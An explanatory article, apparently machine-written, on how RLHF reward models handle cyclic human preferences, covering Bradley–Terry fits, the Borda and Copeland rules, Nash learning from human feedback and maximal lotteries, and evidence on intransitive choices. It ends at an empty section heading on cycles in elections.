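# Fine-tuning AI on cyclic human preferences: Nash learning and maximal lotteries

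## Fine-tuning on human comparisons, and judgments that form a cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but people can tell which of two attempts is better. With language models, people compare answers to the same prompt, a statistical model turns their choices into scores, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Giving each answer one score ranks the answers from worst to best, but human preferences can form a cycle, in which a majority prefers answer a to answer b, b to c, and c to a. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and a family of related methods allow for such cycles by training the model towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparison. Voting theorists have studied these mixtures,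 now usually called maximal lotteries, since the 1960s.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two 2011 papers that replaced numerical rewards with comparisons. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now part of what developers call post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (RLHF and its relatives), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the reward. Cycles are a problem for preference fine-tuning because two people can reasonably differ over which of two condolence letters is better, whereas a check on a sum gives the same result whoever runs it.

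### From comparisons to a reward model

The developer samples two or more answers to a prompt from the model and asks an annotator to compare them. Annotators can often indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred for training. Much later work followed the approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

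In an election, every voter typically ranks every candidate. In RLHF, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, each annotator sees only a small subset of the possible answers, and only a small subset of annotators sees any given answer. The developer therefore needs a way to generalise from the pairs people compared to the pairs they did not. Standard RLHF uses a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer one number.

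Write x for a prompt and y and y′ for two answers to it. Let P(y ≻ y′ | x) be the share of people who prefer y to y′, and r(x, y) the score of answer y. The Bradley–Terry model links the two:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

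To fit the scores, the developer usually takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower.

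The formula also determines the odds for pairs that nobody compared. Suppose people prefer a to b by odds of 2 to 1, and b to c by odds of 2 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so people must prefer a to c by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. This inference lets a reward model learn a lot from sparse data, but it fails when preferences form a cycle.

### From the reward model to a policy

A policy, written π, is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability π(y | x). The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before preference fine-tuning. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

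$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer 𝔼 is an average over prompts x from a collection ρ, and the inner one an average over answers y sampled from the policy. The first term is therefore the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

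$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to answers that the reference policy rarely gives. If the reference policy gives three answers a third of the time each and π always gives the same one of them, the divergence is log 3, about 1.1. The penalty is β times the divergence.

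The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A policy trained too hard to maximize its scores can produce text that scores well but that people dislike.

If training reached the exact maximum, the new policy would be the reference policy reweighted by the scores: π(y | x) would be proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). So β decides how much a small lead counts. Take two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with scores 0.1 apart. At β = 0.05 the leading answer gets 88% of the probability. At β = 0.01 it gets more than 99.99%. Developers have used very small weights: Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a value of 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed under 100 in those runs, the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and the paper allows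 that it may have been unnecessary. (The same paper calls its scoring function a "preference model". In the NLHF literature, and from here on, that term means something else: a function that takes two answers at once.)

### Three consistent people and an inconsistent group

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. Ana, Bob and Carla rank three colours, which can stand for three answers to one prompt.

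| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | red | green | blue |
| 2nd | blue | red | green |
| 3rd | green | blue | red |

All three rankings are consistent. Ana, for example, prefers red to blue and blue to green, and she also prefers red to green. We can now count the votes one pair at a time.

| Contest | Ana | Bob | Carla | Result | Winner's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red or blue | red | red | blue | red, 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
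| blue or green | blue | green | blue | blue, 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| green or red | red | green | green | green, 2 to 1 | 1/3 |

The margin of one answer over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second, here 2/3 − 1/3. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer. The three colours have no Condorcet winner because each loses to one of the others. They form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red.

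No set of scores can reproduce this. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the argument for a similar cycle, and for the colours it takes one line:

$$r(\text{red}) > r(\text{blue}) > r(\text{green}) > r(\text{red})$$

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because each colour's score would have to be greater than itself. Equal scores don't work either, because they stand for even splits and these people split 2 to 1 every time. Applied to the first two contests, the odds rule from earlier predicts that 80% of people prefer red to green, but only 33% do. A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such votes, and the resulting scores track each answer's average win rate (its Borda score), but they cannot describe the three contests.

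A more sophisticated reward model could not get round this, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They drop the logistic curve and require only that the answer a majority prefers gets the higher score. Assuming no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. The Bradley–Terry model also has to match the size of each majority, so it can misfit even without a cycle. For example, suppose people prefer a to b and b to c by 2 to 1, and 60% prefer a to c. Scores that fit the first two comparisons put the answers in the right order, but wrongly predict that 80% prefer a to c.

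A set of answers can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, although the colours have a cycle and no such winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, but no reward model can rank the other three consistently with the votes. Cycles can also be fragile. If Carla swaps her second and third choices, red beats both green and blue, and the cycle disappears.

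### Where a cycle can come from

A cycle in a table of votes may have any of three causes, and they call for different responses.

One person's judgments can form a cycle. An annotator might pick the shorter of two answers when they seem about equally accurate, and the more accurate one when the gap is obvious. Given answers a, b and c, each slightly longer and slightly more accurate than the one before, this annotator would pick a over b and b over c, because each difference in accuracy is too small to matter, but would pick c over a, because the difference between those two is obvious. Psychologists have studied such patterns at least since Amos Tversky's work of 1969, and how often people show them is still disputed. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the answers to each prompt, so one contractor's judgments on one prompt could not form a cycle, even if the contractor's underlying preferences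 did. Cycles can appear in the data when annotators compare each pair of answers separately.

A group can also produce a cycle when each person in it is consistent, as the colours example shows. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which introduced NLHF, gives a similar example in which three people score three answers, with the same 2-to-1 splits. Nobody in these examples has made a mistake, so asking them to take more care would not remove the cycles.

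Noise from slips, fatigue, and guesses between answers of nearly equal quality can also produce cycles. If three answers have a true order and each label independently has a 75% chance of matching it, one label per pair produces a cycle 19% of the time. With nine labels per pair and a majority vote, that falls to about 5%. If people cannot tell the three answers apart, each majority is equally likely to favor either answer, and the majorities form a cycle 25% of the time, even with nine labels per pair. But for a large population divided evenly among people like Ana, Bob and Carla, more labels make the cycle clearer.

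Standard RLHF treats conflict between annotators as noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting choices are imperfect readings of one shared truth. This assumption is reasonable for many prompts, but the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors fits careless labelling of a shared view just as well as careful labelling of different views. Since a typical annotator sees few of the answers, ordinary comparison data seldom include one person's judgments on all three pairs of a triple. The three causes can then produce much the same data.

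### What the alternatives replace

NLHF and its relatives make two changes to the standard pipeline. The first is to replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the share of people who would prefer the first answer. These estimates don't have to come from differences between scores, so the model can represent a cycle such as red over blue, blue over green and green over red, whether the cycle reflects real preferences or only noise.

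The other change is to the goal. A cycle has no top score to maximize, so the methods look for an equilibrium, meaning a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy. For the three colours, that policy gives each colour a third of the time. Always answering "red" is not an equilibrium, because a rival that always answers "green" would win two votes in three.

Munos and colleagues believe that in such cases the equilibrium is more in line with the diversity of human preferences than the single answer that reward maximisation would pick, and they support this with a worked example. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties and as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Under these conditions, if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time and does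 not reflect the preference of the other 49%. Much human disagreement is of this kind, with a majority against a minority and no cycle.

Variety in the finished model can also come from the original policy rather than from people's judgments. With a large enough KL penalty, a policy that gave several answers before fine-tuning will still give several afterwards, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that the original proportions are not guaranteed to match what people want. The finished model's mixture of answers preserves human disagreement only if its proportions follow the judgments people gave and change when those judgments change.

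## What a reward model does with conflicting judgments

No set of scores can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, but a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to cyclic votes still gets scores. When people disagree, the fit has to favour some judgments over others, so it acts as a voting rule even if the developer didn't mean to choose one. Under idealised conditions, this rule is the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate.

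### Why the fit follows average win rates

Fix one prompt, and let μ be the distribution from which the developer draws answers to compare. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn comparison answer in the eyes of a randomly drawn person:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved for RLHF, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that a Bradley–Terry fit scores y above y′ exactly when y has the higher Borda score. The Borda score here counts an answer compared with itself as a tie, worth one half. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a free choice of score for every answer. They also add a small penalty on large scores, because without it the loss sometimes has no minimum. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof and trace the key equation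 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

With unlimited data, the loss from the previous section becomes an average over pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss flat. Differentiating with respect to r(y) gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \mu(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

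and setting this to zero gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

The left side is the answer's actual average win rate, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. The fit therefore gets every answer's average right, even if it gets every individual contest wrong. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Since f increases with t and Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every answer y, ranking answers by r gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

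The proof doesn't depend on why the judgments conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator followed. Anthropic's public dataset, for example, mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. They also imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority a little and harms poorer students a lot, but each comparison records only which answer a user preferred, not how much the answer mattered to them.

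### Five voters and an irrelevant colour

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which the Borda winner differs from the majority's first choice. Two of five voters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The last column below gives the predictions of the best Bradley–Terry fit when the developer compares all three pairs equally often.

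| Contest | Votes | Actual share for the first colour | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| red or blue | 2 to 3 | 40% | 58% |
| red or green | 5 to 0 | 100% | 82% |
| blue or green | 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% |

Red gets 7 votes over its two contests, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest score. Yet three of the five voters put blue first, which makes blue the Condorcet winner. The votes contain no cycle, since the majorities rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 70% of its votes, and its fitted win rates of 58% against blue and 82% against green also average 70%, as the theorem requires. But the fitted scores put red ahead of blue, while most voters prefer blue to red.

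Without green on the list, blue beats red by 3 to 2 and gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. A rule that lets a third option reverse the ranking of two others violates what voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Green had put red ahead because all five voters prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. This gives red a two-vote gain over blue, which outweighs its one-vote loss in their direct contest.

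One defence of red is that no voter ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrower majority, and they give the usual complaint that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that fine-tuned models may feel like a "safe average" partly for this reason, which is plausible but inferred from the theorem, not measured. The compromise defence is also hard to reconcile with the two-colour case, because it is odd that red should stop being the better compromise between these five people once green is left out.

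Voters can exploit the rule too. If the three blue supporters falsely rank red last, the totals become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Red's fitted score is only about 0.3 higher than blue's. But if the reference policy gives the two colours equally often and β is 0.05, the optimal policy gives red about 450 times as often as blue. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model on such votes, it gave red nearly every time.

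### What happens in a perfect cycle

In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, each colour wins two thirds of the votes in one contest and one third in the other, so the reward model fits the same score to all three. A policy trained on exactly equal scores would stay at the reference policy.

In practice, fitted scores never tie exactly. With 2,000 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, sampling error alone typically puts two of the scores about 0.06 apart. At β = 0.01, that gap makes the higher-scoring colour about 400 times as likely as the other if they started out equally likely. Reducing the typical gap to 0.01 would take some 70,000 comparisons on this single prompt. Even then, at β = 0.001, the value Anthropic reported in 2022, the leading colour would be 22,000 times as likely. Which colour leads is a matter of luck, so a fresh sample of votes from the same people could produce a model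 that always gives a different colour.

### The answers used for comparison

The Borda score depends on the distribution μ, so the ranking depends on which answers the developer happened to draw. In the five-voter example, blue's win rate against red or blue answers is 10 percentage points higher than red's, but red's win rate against green answers is 40 points higher than blue's. So if a share g of the comparison answers is green, red comes first when 0.4g > 0.1(1 − g), or when g is above one fifth.

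Developers usually sample these answers from the language model itself, so the result depends partly on how often the model produces each answer. Suppose one sampled answer in ten is green, and blue leads. Adding two paraphrases of the green answer raises green's share to three answers in twelve, or 25%, and red then leads. Language models routinely produce this kind of repetition because they phrase the same substantive answer in many ways.

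Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, formalize this as a requirement that adding a near-duplicate should barely change the scores of existing answers, and that the duplicate should score about the same as the original. They prove that the standard fit does not meet this requirement. Their fix weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set, so a group of paraphrases together gets roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. The weighted fit is guaranteed to meet the requirement if people's preferences change smoothly as answers change, with distances measured in some numerical representation of the text.

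The developer has to choose that representation, and Halpern and colleagues note that the result is only as good as the choice. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" should not count as near-duplicates. Weighting also doesn't settle how much of the space green should occupy, and with the five voters, that share determines whether red or blue comes first.

### Labels reduced to majority votes

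The developer can make the fit follow the majority on each pair by replacing all the votes on that pair, before training, with one label for the answer that most people preferred. Every share P(y ≻ z) is then 0 or 1. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, an answer's Borda score becomes a count of the contests it wins, and ranking by that count is called the Copeland rule. With the five voters, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so the fit ranks blue first.

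The Copeland rule is Condorcet consistent, meaning it ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes, mainly to remove what they regard as noise. So the Borda theorem describes standard RLHF when the reward model is fitted to individual votes, but much actual practice may be closer to Copeland.

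Majority labels don't resolve a cycle. Red, blue and green each win one contest, so their scores tie again. Majority labels also don't remove the effect of duplicates within a cycle. Adding a copy of green puts blue in the lead, because blue beats both greens.

Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, so a 51–49 split produces the same label as a unanimous one. With ordinary labels, a 60–40 split between two answers gives a score gap of about 0.4. A policy that starts with equal probabilities and trains at β = 1 would then give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. At β = 0.05, it would give the majority's answer over 3,000 times as often as the other, but the split could still be recovered from the scores.

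### The case that ordinary RLHF already respects majorities

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why RLHF works well even though it violates most of the standard requirements on voting rules. The paper argues that a developer who buys one label per comparison is running the Copeland rule without knowing it.

If exactly one annotator compares each pair of distinct answers to a prompt, the share of annotators preferring either answer is 0 or 1, as with majority labels. Different annotators may handle different pairs, and the labels may form cycles even when they all come from one person. With one annotator per pair, the fitted reward model is Condorcet consistent, and if the labels form a complete order, its scores reproduce that order.

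The published proof sets the slope of the loss to zero, as above, which works only if the loss has a minimum at finite scores. If an answer wins all its comparisons, the loss has no such minimum, because raising that answer's score always lowers the loss. The small penalty used by Siththaranjan and colleagues restores the minimum without changing the ranking.

The theorem is correct with that repair, but it applies to the labels in the dataset, where the "majority" on each pair is one person. Suppose the developer makes a new random draw from the five voters for each pair. Blue, the group's Condorcet winner, wins both of its contests and comes first 36% of the time. Red does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and the scores tie. So a procedure that is Condorcet consistent on its labels puts red first more often here than the group's actual Condorcet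 winner. If one randomly drawn voter labels all three pairs, blue comes first 60% of the time, because 60% of the voters prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues defend collecting a single label per pair because a second would double the annotation bill. That seems right for much commercial data, though developers who take majority votes must collect several labels per pair. The requirement that someone compares every pair holds when a contractor ranks a small batch of answers, as InstructGPT's contractors did. All the labels on a prompt then come from one person, and the theorem guarantees only that the scores reproduce that person's ranking. The requirement does not hold for the much larger set of answers the model could give. Many public datasets contain just two answers per prompt, so no cycle can arise and Borda and Copeland agree.

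A reward model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot give each prompt its own independent scores. When many people label similar prompts once each, their judgments affect the same parameters, and the fit probably moves back towards average win rates. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of tight annotation budgets, and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several votes per pair.

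### Scores computed from features

All the results so far assume that each answer's score can be set independently. In practice, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from it. Raising one answer's score therefore raises or lowers the scores of other answers.

A reward model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every voter agrees on them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) constructs such cases for scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features. Fitting chooses one set of weights for all the comparisons at once, and the total loss can be lower with a unanimous pair ranked wrongly if that pair differs only in features that matter little elsewhere. Training on majority labels makes these linear scores follow a consistent majority order where the features can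 express it, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only majorities must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference.

Other procedures do better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) sets up a linear program whose solutions all respect unanimity, Condorcet winners and consistent majority orders. But when the majorities form a cycle, no consistent order exists, so every solution meets the last requirement automatically.

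Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why a richer embedding improves a reward model's fit to people's judgments only up to a point. They compare the model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows the true share for every pair, and split the excess exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from disagreements that the embedding captures but no single score can express.

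In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, an embedding that cannot tell red from green must give both colours the same score and predict an even split between them. An embedding that distinguishes all three colours removes this error and exposes the cycle. The best scores are still equal, and the excess loss is still about 0.057 for each comparison of two different colours, but all of it is now agreement cost instead of embedding loss.

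Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on three real datasets, of jokes (Jester), sushi (Sushi) and chatbot answers (MT-Bench). As they made the embedding more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward model need not use extra features, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, adding them cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. The rise in the total at high detail must therefore have another cause, such as limited data, imperfect fitting or the bounds the researchers placed on the scores. Whatever the cause, as reward models get better at telling answers apart, any cycles in people's judgments account for a larger part of the remaining error.

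## Testing whether human judgments are cyclic

How much cycles hurt a reward model depends on how often they occur in people's judgments, and there is little direct evidence on this. Psychologists have tested individuals for cycles for over fifty years, and political scientists have counted cycles in elections. But nobody seems to have published how often majorities form a cycle over answers to the same prompt, which is the case that matters most in fine-tuning. The closest measurement compares whole chatbots across many prompts. The preferences there differ slightly from what scores can express, but that difference may not involve a majority cycle.

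### How noise produces false cycles

Suppose people's true order is a, then b, then c, and a researcher collects one label for each of the three pairs. Write p_ab for the chance that a label favours a over b, and likewise for the other pairs. If the labels are independent, they form a cycle with probability

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{ab}\,p_{bc}\,(1-p_{ac}) + (1-p_{ab})(1-p_{bc})\,p_{ac}$$

The first term covers the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a, and the second covers its reverse. When all three chances equal p, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), so guessing produces a cycle 25% of the time. If 55% of labels follow the true order on every pair, they produce one 24.75% of the time. One label per pair therefore can't distinguish a weak but consistent order from no order at all.

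Collecting more labels on each pair reduces the chance of a false cycle, but slowly when majorities are narrow. This table gives that chance when the researcher takes the majority label for each pair.

| Chance that a label follows the true order | 1 label per pair | 9 labels | 101 labels | 301 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no true order) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 24.75% | 23.5% | 13% | 4% |
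| 80% | 16% | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Annotators' actual accuracy may be close to the 80% row. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied how people want chatbots to use remembered information, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had first called it slightly better. If each judgment independently matches a fixed underlying preference with probability p, two judgments agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement implies that p is 80%. This is a rough estimate from ten people. Also, a and c are often easier to tell apart than neighbouring answers, which would lower the 16%.

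Extra labels only average out errors that are independent of one another. If most annotators are biased toward confident prose, a thousand labels will still contain that bias.

Noise can also hide a real cycle. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, each majority is 2 to 1. A researcher who asks one randomly drawn person about each pair will see a cycle only a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the labels were coin flips. If the researcher collects nine such labels per pair and takes the majority, the figure rises to 63%.

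### Tversky's gambles and their reanalysis

The best-known evidence that one person's choices can form a cycle comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments. Tversky built five gambles, the first of which offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a circle, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last.

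Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cyclic choices. These eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, over five sessions, and most behaved as predicted. A second experiment, with profiles of college applicants instead of gambles, gave similar results. Because Tversky selected the participants for their tendency to cycle, neither experiment can show how common that tendency is.

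People who choose between the same two gambles 20 times don't always choose the same one, so Tversky needed a definition of transitivity that allows for variation. He tested a condition now called weak stochastic transitivity, under which someone who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, should choose a over c at least half the time. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, also lists two stricter versions, moderate and strong. The strong version, which choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model always meet, requires the a-over-c rate to be at least as high as the higher of the other two rates.

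Researchers later objected to Tversky's statistical test and then to the condition it tested, weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that the test overstated the significance of the violations. With a corrected test, only one of the eight students violated the condition significantly.

In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that even a clear violation would not show that anyone had a cyclic preference. Someone might hold a consistent ranking at every moment but change it from time to time, favouring prizes on one day and odds on another. This person's choice rates over many sessions would then mix several rankings, just as the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla do, and could violate weak stochastic transitivity in the same way. What such a person cannot violate is

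$$P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) + P(c \succ a) \le 2$$

because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements. By the same argument, the sum is at least 1. When Regenwetter and co-authors applied this kind of test, the data from many experiments designed to elicit intransitive choice turned out to be compatible with transitive preferences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raised a similar objection in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study that had sorted people by a numerical index of intransitivity. They argued that the index had no basis in a model of choice, and they reclassified the participants using both weak stochastic transitivity and the changing-rankings model.

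Choice rates can be compatible with transitive preferences without proving that preferences are transitive. With three options, the two limits on the sum exclude only a third of all possible combinations of choice rates, though with five options there are many more ways to fail the test.

Some later experiments do point to real cycles in individuals. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries so that anyone who always picks the one more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle. For example, suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. Butler and Pogrebna looked for such cycles and tested whether transitive preferences with noise could explain them. A follow-up with the same design gave 22 people each choice 60 times over 30 sessions.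 Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time.

Ordinary judgments seem to violate transitivity less often. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could call two motives equally important. About 60% of them had no violations, and the average violation rate was 4%, compared with 52% for random answers, though the highest individual rate was 55%. An individual annotator's comparisons of chatbot answers can therefore form cycles but probably seldom do, and cycles are most likely when the annotator has to weigh small differences in one quality against small differences in another.

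### How often random voters produce a cycle

Voting theorists have calculated how often a group of consistent people would form a cycle by chance. They usually assume that every ranking is equally likely for every voter, which is called impartial culture. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. They form a cycle only if their rankings are three different rotations of the same order, as Ana, Bob and Carla's are. There are two such sets of rankings and six ways to assign each set to the voters, giving 12 cases out of 216, or 1 in 18.

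With very many voters, the chance rises to about 8.8%. It stays well below the 25% for coin flips because each voter's three judgments must be consistent with one another. The number of options matters more than the number of voters. In simulations with 25 voters, no option was a Condorcet winner in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24% with five and 47.5% with ten.

A language model can give far more than ten answers to a prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three labellers, the chance of a cycle somewhere among n answers approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. With three labellers under impartial culture, any three answers have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, and because the groups are independent, at least one forms a cycle with probability 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 answers, the same calculation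 gives 99.7%. Both figures are underestimates, because they leave out every triple that mixes answers from different groups.

Their theorem also covers the Luce model, which allows some answers to be better than others. Each answer has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice, each answer having probability proportional to its weight, then removes that answer and repeats this with the rest until all are ranked. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, the ranking a, b, c has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. Liu and colleagues assume that all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, however many answers there are.

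Under the same assumption, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks as a power of the number of answers. For m labellers, ignoring logarithmic factors, it is of order

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three labellers this is 1/√n, so four times as many answers roughly halve the chance. For five labellers it is n to the power −2/3, and for any even number 1/n. The result survives a minority of labellers with arbitrary rankings, as long as more than half of the panel follows the Luce model. Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF will usually have a mixture as its equilibrium.

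That conclusion depends heavily on the panel being small. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is a Bradley–Terry model, so the population from which the labellers come has no cycle when the weights differ. Cycles arise because a few labellers are a noisy sample of that population. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, cycles disappear as labellers are added. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three labellers produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and 101 labellers less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem requires the number of answers to grow, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

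Strong agreement among labellers delays the effect but doesn't prevent it. Suppose labellers prefer one answer to each of its rivals 99% of the time, and the rivals are equally good. With three labellers and ten rivals, that answer is a Condorcet winner more than 99% of the time. With a million rivals, the chance that any Condorcet winner exists is below 1%. A model could produce a million answers to an open question, but no developer compares that many, and most of them would be close paraphrases. The Luce model treats paraphrases as independent competitors, which probably makes cycles look more common than they are.

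Agreement about what matters can rule out cycles even when people disagree about which answer is best. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each labeller prefers whichever answer is closer to their favourite length. Then the majority preferences of an odd number of labellers can't form a cycle, because the majority always agrees with the labeller whose favourite length is in the middle. When answers differ in several qualities, cycles are possible but can still be rare. In a spatial model where voters prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own, the chance of a cycle among three candidates was 5% with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

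### Cycles in elections

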